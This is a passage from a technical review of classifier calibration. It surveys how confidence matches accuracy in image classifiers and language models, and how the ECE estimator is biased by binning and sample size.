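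The paper advises choosing the training epoch by refinement and then recalibrating. It tested this advice by training a ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet ten times each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Selecting the epoch by validation NLL after temperature scaling generally gave a lower test NLL than selecting it by raw validation NLL, even though both procedures ended with temperature scaling. The method also helped on most of the larger datasets in a collection of tabular datasets, but the results on small or easy ones were noisy.

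The two minimums can also occur in the opposite order. The paper analyses logistic regression with many inputs and a penalty on large weights, treating a weaker penalty as analogous to longer training. Calibration error usually reaches its minimum first when most inputs are about equally informative, as in the image networks, but refinement error does when a few informative inputs are mixed with many poor ones. In one example, choosing the penalty that minimized refinement error and then recalibrating lowered NLL by 2%, and the largest reduction in any setting was 25%.

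The first case resembles the weight decay experiment of Guo and colleagues, in which the best calibration required a stronger penalty than the highest accuracy did. The second suggests that the divergence between accuracy and calibration seen in image networks may not occur with other kinds of data.

### How real networks differ from the theories

All of these arguments simplify deep learning, each in a different place.

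| Argument | What it assumes | What differs in a deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Logit scaling | Separable training data and unlimited training time | Training stops, and weight decay limits the logits |
| Bai and colleagues | Normal inputs, a correct linear model and no regularization | The network learns its own features and often has more weights than examples |
| Błasiok and colleagues | Two classes and a loss measured on the whole population | There are many classes, and training uses a sample |
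| Fujisawa and Futami | Two classes, a kernel method and a penalty on the whole function | Weight decay penalizes individual weights |
| *Rethinking Early Stopping* | Two normally distributed classes and a linear classifier | There are many classes, and the logits need not be normal |

The ratio d/n has no obvious counterpart in a deep network. The ResNet-110 has over a million weights, and Guo and colleagues trained it on 45,000 images, so if d counts every weight, the ratio is far outside the range the theorem covers. The last layer alone is a logistic regression with far fewer inputs than there are images, but it violates the theorem's assumption that the inputs do not depend on the training labels, because the earlier layers learned those inputs from the same images and labels.

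The assumption of normally distributed classes is easier to check, because it implies that one temperature removes all the calibration error. A single temperature did remove nearly all of the ResNet-110's top-label ECE on CIFAR-100, but Kull and colleagues found that it removed only about half of the same design's class-wise error. The model with a single length and a single direction therefore describes a network's overall overconfidence well, but leaves out errors that differ from class to class.

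## Surveys of later image classifiers

Since Guo and colleagues published their results in 2017, developers have built image classifiers without convolution, pretrained them on hundreds of millions of images, and blended or softened the training labels. Several research groups have downloaded released models and measured their calibration on the same test images to check whether more accurate classifiers were still less calibrated.

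### Accurate models with low ECE

The 2021 survey by Minderer and colleagues covers 180 models from 16 families (a family is usually one design in several sizes). Its main comparison uses 28 models from eight families. The oldest is AlexNet, the first convolutional network to win the ImageNet competition. The newer ones include Vision Transformers (ViTs), MLP-Mixers and BiT, a ResNet design trained on a large labelled collection before its final training on ImageNet. The survey also includes CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text and classifies a photograph by comparing it with the names of the classes.

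Before any recalibration, the ViTs, MLP-Mixers and BiT models were highly accurate and better calibrated than AlexNet. They were also better calibrated than the two ImageNet networks of Guo and colleagues, which had ECEs of 5.5% and 6.3%. Guo and colleagues' 2017 figures used 15 bins, while the survey used 100. More bins usually raise ECE, so the difference in binning can't explain the later models' lower scores. CLIP was also well calibrated for its accuracy.

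Temperature scaling shows that the newer families improved in different ways. After scaling, the smallest BiT model had an ECE of 1.85%, almost the same as the 2017 ResNet-152's 1.86%. BiT's advantage over the older ResNets therefore came mostly from logits that were already close to the right scale. The ViTs and MLP-Mixers remained better calibrated after scaling, so they also had less of the miscalibration that a single temperature cannot remove.

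### Model size and pretraining

Within most families, the larger models made fewer errors but had a slightly higher ECE after temperature scaling. In one pair of ViTs, the larger model had a lower error rate (11.8% versus 19.4%) but a higher ECE (1.7% versus 1.0%). This trend resembles the 2017 results for depth and width, but the effect is much smaller. In ResNeXt-WSL, however, a convolutional family trained using social media hashtags, the larger models were better on both measures. Among BiT models, the direction of the trend depends on the number of bins used to calculate ECE.

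Differences between model families were harder to explain by size. At the same accuracy, ViTs were better calibrated than BiT models, and changing a BiT model's size did not eliminate the difference.

Minderer and colleagues also tested whether the amount of pretraining data mattered by comparing BiT models pretrained on three datasets and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The table gives ECE after temperature scaling for a 50-layer model of standard width and a 101-layer model three times as wide.

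| Pretraining data | Images | 50 layers | 101 layers, triple width |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 1.85% | 2.72% |
| ImageNet-21k | 12.8 million | 1.82% | 3.11% |
| JFT-300 | 300 million | 1.85% | 2.36% |

More data made the models more accurate but had no consistent effect on calibration. In a further experiment, the researchers varied the number of images and training steps separately. The number of images again made little difference. More steps lowered the larger model's error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised its ECE from 1.9% to 2.8%.

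These results do not necessarily contradict the experiments of Carrell and colleagues, in which a supply of fresh images kept small networks calibrated. Every BiT model finished its training on the same 1.3 million ImageNet images, so each could fit those labels closely regardless of its pretraining data. The figures in the table also come after temperature scaling, which removes most of the overconfidence that close fitting produces, so they show only that more pretraining data did not reduce the remaining error.

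### Newer models that are underconfident

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older designs (ResNet, ViT and Swin Transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that uses some ideas from transformers. BEiT and EVA are transformers first trained to predict hidden parts of images.

On ImageNet, the newer models were more accurate but had higher ECEs. The survey gives these figures for ConvNeXt and the ViT:

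| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 86.2% | 9.4% | 1.6% |
| ViT | 81.8% | 3.8% | 2.1% |

The reliability diagrams show that the newer models were underconfident, whereas the older ones were overconfident. ECE doesn't capture this difference, so the ECE figures alone look like a repeat of the 2017 trend. Mean confidence can differ from accuracy by at most the ECE, so ConvNeXt's mean confidence was at least 76.8%. If the model was underconfident at nearly every confidence level, its mean confidence was close to 76.8%, about nine points below its accuracy.

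Rescaling ConvNeXt's logits with a single temperature, which made its predictions more confident, removed most of its calibration error. The more accurate model then had a slightly lower ECE. The trade-off between accuracy and calibration in this survey therefore comes mostly from the size of the logits.

In the earlier survey by Minderer and colleagues, most models were slightly overconfident on ordinary ImageNet images, but the EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family was strongly underconfident. It was also the only family trained with label smoothing.

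### A survey of 523 ImageNet classifiers

Six models are too few to establish a relationship between accuracy and calibration. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) measured the ECE of 523 ImageNet classifiers from two public collections, using 15 equal-width bins. Across all of them, ECE had almost no correlation with accuracy or the number of parameters.

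Within a single family, the correlation was usually strong, but its direction varied. Larger and more accurate DLA networks, a convolutional design, had higher ECEs, while larger XCiTs, a type of transformer, had lower ones.

Some ViTs were among the best calibrated models. Six had an ECE of about 1% or less, and the lowest was 0.54%, for a very small ViT. Other ViTs did much worse, even some trained on similar amounts of data, so the architecture alone does not explain the good results. Galil and colleagues compared the training settings but found no clear explanation. An earlier version of the survey, *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022), covered 484 models and called ViT by far the best architecture. The later version limits that conclusion to ViTs trained with particular recipes.

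Galil and colleagues also compared pairs of models that differed in only one training technique. Of these techniques, knowledge distillation improved ECE the most. In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce a teacher network's probabilities, which are usually less extreme than ordinary labels. The student often became better calibrated than its teacher, so copying the teacher's calibration does not fully explain the result, and the reason is still an open question.

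Temperature scaling usually lowered ECE but raised it for some models, which is possible because it minimizes NLL and not ECE.

### Calibration under distribution shift

All the results so far use test images that resemble the training images. In practice, a classifier may be given blurred photographs, foggy scenes or drawings that differ from its training data, which is called distribution shift. Accuracy usually falls faster than confidence under shift, which pushes models towards overconfidence.

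Minderer and colleagues tested calibration on corrupted images using ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and compression, at five strengths. Error rates and ECE generally rose with the strength of the corruption, but ECE rose more slowly for ViTs and MLP-Mixers than for the other model families. The effect of size reversed under strong corruption, where the larger models in most families were better calibrated than the smaller ones, especially after temperature scaling on clean images.

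They found a similar pattern on three other collections: new photographs gathered by ImageNet's original procedure, artistic renditions of its classes, and photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Across these shifted datasets, more accurate models tended to be better calibrated. Some correlation is expected, because random noise in a model's predictions would increase both classification error and calibration error.

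In the tests by Hekler and colleagues, image corruption lowered the ECE of the newer, underconfident models but raised that of the older ones. On the new ImageNet photographs, ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points for the newer models and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older ones.

A model that is underconfident on clean images can have a lower ECE on harder ones without handling shift well. Suppose its accuracy falls from 86% on clean images to 60% on blurred ones, while its mean confidence falls from 77% to 62%. The gap shrinks from nine points to two because the usual drift towards overconfidence offsets the initial underconfidence. A stronger blur would make the model clearly overconfident.

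The same example shows how temperature scaling can worsen calibration. A temperature fitted on the clean images would raise mean confidence on them to about 86%. If it also raised mean confidence on the blurred images from 62% to 72%, the gap on those images would grow from 2 points to 12. Hekler and colleagues observed this effect with EVA, where temperature scaling raised ECE by 1.8 points at the second-highest corruption strength and by 3.4 points at the highest. Recalibration improved ConvNeXt's calibration on the new ImageNet photographs but worsened it on the images selected to be difficult.

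The unscaled models are better calibrated only when the shift is about the right size to cancel their underconfidence. Even under severe shifts, the newer models had lower ECEs after recalibration than the older ones.

Minderer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about label smoothing. They trained the same EfficientNet design with different amounts of it and tested the networks on corrupted images. Before temperature scaling, the best amount depended on how strong the corruption was. After scaling, the network trained without label smoothing had the lowest ECE at every strength.

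### Medical images

Hekler and colleagues then took ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT models that had already learned from ImageNet and trained them further on four medical datasets:

- 780 breast ultrasound images, showing benign or malignant lesions;
- 5,586 chest X-rays of children, with or without pneumonia;
- 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, in seven classes;
- 109,309 retinal scans, in four classes.

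The two convolutional designs, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four datasets. The researchers suggest that convolution suits medical images because it picks out local patterns, but they did not test this explanation. The breast ultrasound results deserve less weight because that dataset has only 780 images for training, validation and testing combined.

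Recalibration helped about as much on the skin lesion dataset as on ImageNet, but less on the other three datasets. Temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable methods there, although more flexible methods had done better on ImageNet.

Hekler and colleagues also corrupted the skin images in 15 ways. ECE rose along with the error rate for all four designs, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. The same designs had shown the opposite pattern on ImageNet, so they attribute the ImageNet pattern to training, particularly the extensive pretraining on similar images. This is some of the best evidence in the survey about causes, because the designs stayed the same while the final training and the task changed.

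### Choosing between accuracy and calibration

Users sometimes have to choose between a more accurate model and a better calibrated one. The rejection test described earlier compared two BiT models, and the more accurate one usually had the lower total penalty. Minderer and colleagues ran the same test on other pairs. In one, a ResNeXt-WSL model had an error rate three percentage points lower than a ViT's, while the ViT had an ECE three points lower. The more accurate model again had the lower total penalty in most practical settings.

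However, this test is a weak measure of the harm from miscalibration. The user rejects a fixed share of predictions, starting with the least confident, so only the order of the confidences matters. Halving every confidence would ruin a model's calibration without changing the total penalty.

Calibration matters when the user sets the threshold from the model's probabilities. Suppose a wrong diagnosis is ten times as bad as sending a scan to a doctor. The user should then send every scan that the model has more than a 10% chance of misclassifying. If the model is underconfident, a user who applies this rule to its stated confidences will send many scans that it classifies correctly more than 90% of the time. A temperature fitted on similar scans would reduce these unnecessary referrals.

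Even when only the ranking of predictions by confidence matters, the more accurate model is not always better. Galil and colleagues compared EfficientNet-V2-XL with a less accurate ViT trained with SAM, the optimizer that gave the lowest ECE in Morosini and colleagues' ResNet-20 experiment. If the user keeps only the ViT's most confident predictions, fewer than half of the total, more than 95% of them are correct. EfficientNet-V2-XL never reaches 95% accuracy, however many predictions the user rejects, because too many of its most confident answers are wrong.

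A model can also rank its predictions well without being well calibrated, or the reverse. Galil and colleagues imagine a model that is right 40% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to its correct predictions and 40% to its wrong ones. Its ECE is 40%, yet a user who accepts only the predictions with 60% confidence never accepts a wrong one.

### How much recalibration corrects

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) tested dozens of recalibration methods on nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset. It reports how much each method improved the predictions, but not how well calibrated the models were before recalibration. The table shows the average improvement from temperature scaling on tasks with more than two classes, with 95% confidence intervals for ECE.

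| Data | Combinations | Fall in ECE (percentage points) | Fall in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, six datasets | 20 | 8.58 ± 2.90 | 0.041 |
| ImageNet | 8 | 3.20 ± 1.59 | 0.003 |
| Tabular data, older models | 520 | 1.12 ± 0.84 | 0.004 |
| Tabular data, newer models | 84 | 0.08 ± 0.13 | 0.000 |

The older tabular models include logistic regression, random forests, boosted trees and two neural networks. The newer ones are mostly neural networks, many of them pretrained, and they had almost no calibration error that temperature scaling could correct. More flexible methods corrected little more. Large calibration errors are therefore not a general property of modern neural networks.

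The comparison is not quite even, though. The benchmark uses the settings with the lowest validation NLL for the tabular models, which rewards good calibration. The image models came from earlier studies, not all of which selected models this way.

A single temperature also left some errors in the image models. On the six image datasets, the best method adjusted the classes separately and allowed for interactions between them. It lowered the Brier score by 0.052, compared with 0.041 for temperature scaling. The two methods lowered ECE by almost the same amount (8.87 and 8.58 points), because top-label ECE doesn't measure most errors in the other classes' probabilities.

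*CalArena* takes its image predictions from Kull and colleagues and from Hekler and colleagues, so it is not an independent check on the surveys, and its averages mix overconfident networks with underconfident ones.

### Why the surveys disagree

| Survey | Models | Bins | Accuracy and ECE on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minderer and colleagues | 180, with 28 in the main comparison | 100 equal-mass | Several accurate new families have a low ECE |
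| Galil and colleagues | 523 | 15 equal-width | Almost no correlation overall, but strong ones within families |
| Hekler and colleagues | 6 | 15 equal-mass | The newer, more accurate models have a higher ECE |

The choice of models explains much of the disagreement. If the correlation can be strongly positive in one family and strongly negative in another, a sample of six models from six families can easily show a trend in either direction. Even models that share a name can differ widely in calibration. The ViT in the smallest survey had an ECE of 3.8%, seven times that of the best ViT among the 523.

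Training recipes probably explain much of the underconfidence. Label smoothing and mixup both lower confidence, and Hekler and colleagues say the newer models were trained with stronger regularization and heavier data augmentation, including CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and mixes the labels in proportion. They did not test which technique was responsible. Galil and colleagues found that advanced augmentation was unlikely to explain why some ViTs did so well, so the recipe that causes underconfidence may not be what produces good calibration.

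Hekler and colleagues describe their bins as equal-mass in one place and equally spaced in another, though they found the same pattern with 25 and 50 bins. No reasonable choice of bins is likely to close a gap as large as the one between 9.4% and 3.8%, but the choice could much more easily account for the half-point gap between ConvNeXt and the ViT after temperature scaling.

The results also look more contradictory than they are because ECE does not show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident. ECE rose from the ResNet-152 of 2017 to ConvNeXt, but the error also changed direction, from overconfidence to underconfidence. An engineer who assumed that all modern networks are overconfident and raised the temperature would therefore make ConvNeXt's calibration worse.

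The labels may account for some of the apparent underconfidence. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) considers images on which human annotators disagree. If 70% of them choose "cat" and the dataset records only the majority's answer, a model that assigns "cat" a probability of 70% looks underconfident on such images. In a small artificial example, temperature scaling lowered ECE on the majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised it from 6.26% to 9.64% on labels drawn in proportion to the annotators' answers. The three surveys score each prediction against a single label, so they cannot detect this effect.

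### What released models cannot separate

In the survey by Hekler and colleagues, all three newer models were pretrained on a collection of 22,000 classes before their final training on ImageNet. Of the three older models, only the ViT had comparable pretraining, while the ResNet and the Swin Transformer were trained on ImageNet alone. The newer models also differ in design and regularization, so the comparison cannot show which of these changes caused the underconfidence.

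Minderer and colleagues had the same difficulty. Neither model size nor the amount of pretraining explained the differences between their model families, and they suggested that architecture was a major cause. But they inferred this largely by elimination, and the families also differed in other parts of the training recipe. The wide spread among ViTs in the survey of 523 models is evidence that the recipe matters a great deal even when the basic design is the same.

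Separating these causes would require training several designs on the same data with the same recipe, then changing one factor at a time. The surveys contain only parts of this experiment, such as the BiT models with different amounts of pretraining and the matched pairs with and without distillation. Hekler and colleagues considered the full experiment beyond the scope of their study because it would require large-scale training.

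## Tests of language models on multiple-choice questions

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) of a text, but it can also act as a classifier. A researcher gives it a question with options lettered A to D, followed by "Answer:", and looks up the probability of each letter as the next token. These probabilities come from a softmax over the model's whole vocabulary.

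Suppose a model gives the letters A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.48, 0.24, 0.06 and 0.02, and the remaining 0.20 goes to other tokens. Dividing the four probabilities by their sum, 0.80, gives 0.60, 0.30, 0.075 and 0.025. The model's answer is A either way, but its confidence is 0.60 with the division and 0.48 without it, so the choice of whether to divide can alone change ECE.

The other kind is stated confidence, which a researcher gets by asking the model to write a percentage next to its answer. This percentage is generated text and need not match the probability of the answer token. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that a model can be well calibrated on one kind and poorly on the other.

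### Early tests of token probabilities

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters after pretraining. They used MMLU, all the multiple-choice tasks in the large BIG-Bench collection, and three other question sets. Each prompt listed the lettered options before the model chose a letter. They calculated ECE for only the chosen answers, using ten equal-mass bins.

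In almost all cases, larger models were more accurate and better calibrated, the opposite of the trend reported for image classifiers in 2017. However, a model's accuracy on a BIG-Bench task had no noticeable correlation with its ECE on that task.

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) compared GPT-4's token probabilities on part of MMLU before and after this post-training and found that ECE rose from 0.7% to 7.4%.

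OpenAI's plots include the probabilities of all four options, so their ECE figures are hard to compare with top-label ECE. Suppose a model always puts all its probability on one option and is wrong 20% of the time. Its top-label ECE is 20%. If all four options count, a quarter of the probabilities are 1 and have a gap of 20 percentage points, while the rest are 0 and have a gap of 6.7 points, so ECE is 10%.

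GPT-4 was much better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was right 93% of the time on answers to which it gave an average probability of 0.96, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time on answers with a similar probability.

### Why post-training changes the probabilities

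Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, which is a proper loss, on so much text that the model sees most of it about once. The generalization-gap account therefore predicts little overconfidence. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) also note in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that developers of language models watch the loss on held-out data and stop training before it rises, while developers of image classifiers often keep training as long as the classification error falls.

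Post-training often rewards good answers instead. Suppose option A is right in 60% of a group of questions that look alike to the model, and option B is right in the other 40%. If the model answers A with probability s and earns 1 point for each correct answer, its expected reward is

0.6s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.2s

which is highest at s = 1. Cross-entropy would be lowest at s = 0.6. Training on the reward alone therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although A is right only 60% of the time.

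Nakkiran and colleagues tested this explanation on three versions of Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. The first had only been pretrained. The second was also trained on example answers with cross-entropy. The third was the second version trained further to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, using a loss that is not proper. The first two were better calibrated than the third, which was significantly miscalibrated. This is good evidence that the loss matters, not just the extra training, although it comes from a single family of models.

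The researchers sampled 50 answers to each open-ended question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 such experiments, with up to 10,000 questions per dataset, nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Their calibration error did not depend on their accuracy, so the improvement in calibration with model size that Kadavath and colleagues found may be specific to multiple-choice questions.

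Pretrained models became underconfident on mathematics problems when they wrote out their reasoning first. The most common of the 50 sampled answers was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of them.

Much of the miscalibration from post-training seems to come from the scale of the logits, as it did for the ResNets tested in 2017. Kadavath and colleagues also tested models trained with human feedback and found them badly miscalibrated, but dividing the logits by a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. They caution that more intensive reward training might cause distortions that a temperature cannot remove.

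### Token probabilities in newer open models

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and six other recent models. Recent comparisons of calibration before and after post-training therefore come from open models, whose developers release both versions.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six such pairs on MMLU with ten equal-width bins. Each cell gives the value for the pretrained model, then for the post-trained model in its usual chat format.

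| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE divided by error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8%, 69.1% | 6.6%, 16.7% | 0.18, 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0%, 79.3% | 5.7%, 10.9% | 0.22, 0.53 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7%, 73.0% | 4.3%, 24.2% | 0.13, 0.89 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4%, 83.2% | 4.0%, 13.7% | 0.21, 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5%, 58.1% | 6.2%, 42.1% | 0.12, 1.01 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0%, 74.5% | 10.3%, 24.5% | 0.38, 0.96 |

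Post-training raised both accuracy and ECE in every pair, with ECE rising by an average of 15.8 percentage points. The post-trained models' ECE was only 2.7 points lower without the chat format, so most of the increase came from the training itself.

Among the post-trained models, the larger one in each family had a much lower ECE, but mainly because it made fewer mistakes. The ratio of ECE to error rate was almost the same for both sizes in a family. For the two Gemma models, ECE was about equal to the error rate, as happens when a model gives nearly every answer a probability close to 100%.

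The test probably used only 285 questions, five from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, because 15 of the 18 accuracies in the full results are exact multiples of 1/285. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model could have a measured ECE of around 5%, so most of the pretrained models may have been better calibrated than their ECEs in the table imply. Most of the increases in ECE after post-training are too large to be noise.

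The paper says its ECE covers all four options, but its numbers fit a calculation that uses only the chosen answer. Gemma 3 4B has a Brier score of 0.416 after post-training, but a score averaged over all four options could not exceed 0.36 at the model's accuracy.

*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 pairs of models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, using MMLU's full set of more than 14,000 questions and several smaller sets. The post-trained models were significantly worse calibrated on many of the confidence measures. Unlike those in the table above, they were not consistently more accurate on multiple-choice questions, so their worse calibration is not simply a side effect of higher accuracy.

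### Stated confidence in recent models

Companies often withhold token probabilities from outsiders, so most tests of the leading models use stated confidence. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished four-option questions. They ran every model three times and used ten equal-width bins. The table shows eight of the models and a human volunteer, who had one minute per question and access to the internet.

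| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 6.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 14.1% |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 19.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 34.4% |

Across all 15 models, the more accurate ones tended to be better calibrated, with a correlation of −0.79 between accuracy and ECE (−0.71 without Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). The researchers stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but with 200 questions per run, the differences among the best few models could easily be due to chance.

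Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question in the test, so the error has changed direction in some recent language models, as it did in some recent image classifiers. On one type, a model could only guess, for example at the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The better models usually gave a confidence of 25% on these questions but were right more often than that.

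Models that interpret images show a similar but looser link between accuracy and calibration. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested ten of them in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, again using ten bins to compute ECE. On the ten-option version of MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images from many subjects, OpenAI's o3 had an ECE of 4.7% and an accuracy of 73.7%. The earlier o1 was almost as accurate, at 70.4%, but had an ECE of 24.5%. GPT-4.1 had an accuracy of 65.0% and an ECE of 32.1%.

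Xuan and colleagues credit o3's result to training that lets it use images in its reasoning. But o4-mini, which they put in the same category, had an ECE of 17.4%, so this ability alone does not ensure a low ECE. Even o3 had an ECE of 24.2% on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) comes close to holding accuracy constant with its LifeEval questions, which are not multiple-choice. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and states the probability that the guess is within a certain number of years. US life tables provide the true probability, so the score does not depend on chance outcomes.

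Ten of the 11 models scored between 53.0% and 54.5%, out of a best possible 56.8%. Their ECEs ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 26.7% for Claude Haiku 3. The five models marketed as reasoning models had an average ECE of 3.7%, and the six ordinary chat models averaged 15.0%. Calibration can therefore differ greatly between similarly accurate models.

Reasoning may not have caused the difference, since the two groups also differ in other ways. *ConfidenceBench* varied the amount of reasoning within GPT-5, and ECE was 7.8% at the low setting, 6.7% at the standard one and 7.6% at the high one. These differences are within the variation between runs.

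Some of the newest models are still overconfident on other tasks. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tests AI agents on question answering. GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of at least 90%. In one condition, 123 such answers had a mean confidence of 98.5% but an accuracy of 82.9%. Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels. On a task of filling gaps in proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports ECEs of 12% for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, 13% for Claude Opus 4.5, and higher values for the other models.

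The argument about rewards doesn't apply directly to stated confidence. Rewarding correct answers raises the probability of the answer token, but the stated percentage is separate text that developers could train to match accuracy. According to the proof study, the developers of its three best models almost certainly did something like this, though this is an inference from the results and not based on knowledge of the training.

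### Comparing ECE across question sets and formats

Differences in ECE are easiest to interpret when the questions, the prompt and the kind of confidence stay the same. A model that seems well calibrated on one set of questions can be overconfident on another. For example, a model that states 85% confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero on a set where 85% of its answers are right, and 25% on a set where 60% are right.

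Michael and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Across their six question sets, stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy averaged 79%. The models were overconfident on logic questions from a law school admission test, where they scored 58.6% on average, but nearly all were underconfident on easier science and reading questions. After cleaning, the sets ranged from 86 logic questions to 2,503 true-or-false questions, so their ECEs are not equally reliable.

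The form of a question can affect calibration even when its content does not change. Xuan and colleagues gave models the same problems with the key information either as an image or as text. The ECE of o1 was 26.5% with images and 10.9% with text, whereas o3 was better calibrated with images (3.7%) than with text (8.1%). Changing the answer options can also affect calibration. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both became much worse.

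Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to estimate the probability that answers to MMLU questions were correct. Each answer appeared once as the model's own reply and once as part of the user's message. When the answer appeared as the model's own reply, stated confidence was 11 points higher on average, and ECE was 8.7 points higher.

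In that experiment, the researchers asked about every option, including the three wrong ones. A model that always states 100% would then have an ECE of 75%, however often its preferred answer is right. This is one reason the six open models had ECEs of 41% to 71% for stated percentages in their chat format, far above their ECEs for token probabilities. This gap therefore doesn't measure how much worse stated confidence is.

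## Simulations that test the ECE estimator

ECE estimates the true calibration error, and its value depends on the bins. Real test data can't show which bins give the most accurate estimate, because nobody knows the classifier's true accuracy at each confidence level.

The true calibration error is known in a simulation because the researcher chooses how often each confidence level occurs and how accurate the classifier is at that level. For example, if confidences are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and accuracy always equals the square of the confidence c, the true error is the average of c − c², or 1/6. The researcher then draws many test sets from this simulated classifier and calculates ECE on each one. The estimator's bias is the average ECE minus the true error.

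### Wide bins and small samples

Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, split the estimation error into a binning bias and a statistical bias.

Binning biases ECE downward because overconfidence and underconfidence in the same bin partly cancel. This bias does not occur when a network is overconfident at every confidence level, even with a single bin.

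The statistical bias pushes ECE up. When bins hold few predictions, the observed accuracy is too high in some and too low in others. ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's gap between accuracy and confidence, so these errors don't average out, and chance variation in either direction counts as miscalibration.

Because the two biases work in opposite directions, the average ECE can be above or below the true error. Adding bins reduces the binning bias but increases the statistical bias. For two-class predictors and B equal-width bins, Futami and Fujisawa prove that the average distance between ECE and the true error is at most

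(1 + L)/B + √(2B ln 2 / n)

where n is the number of test examples and L limits how fast accuracy can change with confidence. The number of bins that minimizes this bound grows with the cube root of n, so eight times as much test data justifies twice as many bins. The bound is too loose to give the size of the error in practice. With 10,000 examples and L = 1, it is lowest at about 49 bins, where it still allows an error of 12 percentage points.

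### The noise floor of a perfectly calibrated classifier

The statistical bias is easy to calculate for a perfectly calibrated classifier. Suppose one bin holds m predictions, all with a confidence close to p. The share of correct predictions varies by chance around p, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/m). Unless the bin is very small, this variation roughly follows a normal distribution, and the average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. The expected gap in the bin is therefore about

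0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/m)

although the true gap is zero. If every bin has the same p and m, this is also the expected ECE. The table shows this noise floor for a calibrated classifier with an accuracy near 0.8 in every equal-mass bin.

| Test examples | 15 bins | 100 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 1.4% |

The floor is lower if accuracy differs between bins. A calibrated classifier that makes half its predictions with 0.98 confidence and half with 0.62 also has an accuracy of 80%, but with 10,000 examples in 100 equal-mass bins its expected ECE is 2.5% instead of 3.2%. The values in the table are roughly the highest possible for a given overall accuracy, test set and number of bins, however the predictions are divided among the bins.

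More test data lowers the floor only if it puts more examples in each bin. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* points out that the expected value of a binned measure does not shrink to zero if the number of examples per bin stays limited.

Subtracting the floor from a measured ECE would overcorrect, because noise inflates the measured gap less when the true gap is large. With 667 predictions in a bin and an accuracy of 0.8, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is 1.55 percentage points. The measured gap then averages 1.2 points when the true gap is zero, 1.8 points when it is 1.55, and 3.1 points when it is 3.1. Once the true gap is about twice the standard deviation, noise rarely reverses the gap's sign, so errors in the two directions cancel on average.

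### Simulations modelled on real networks

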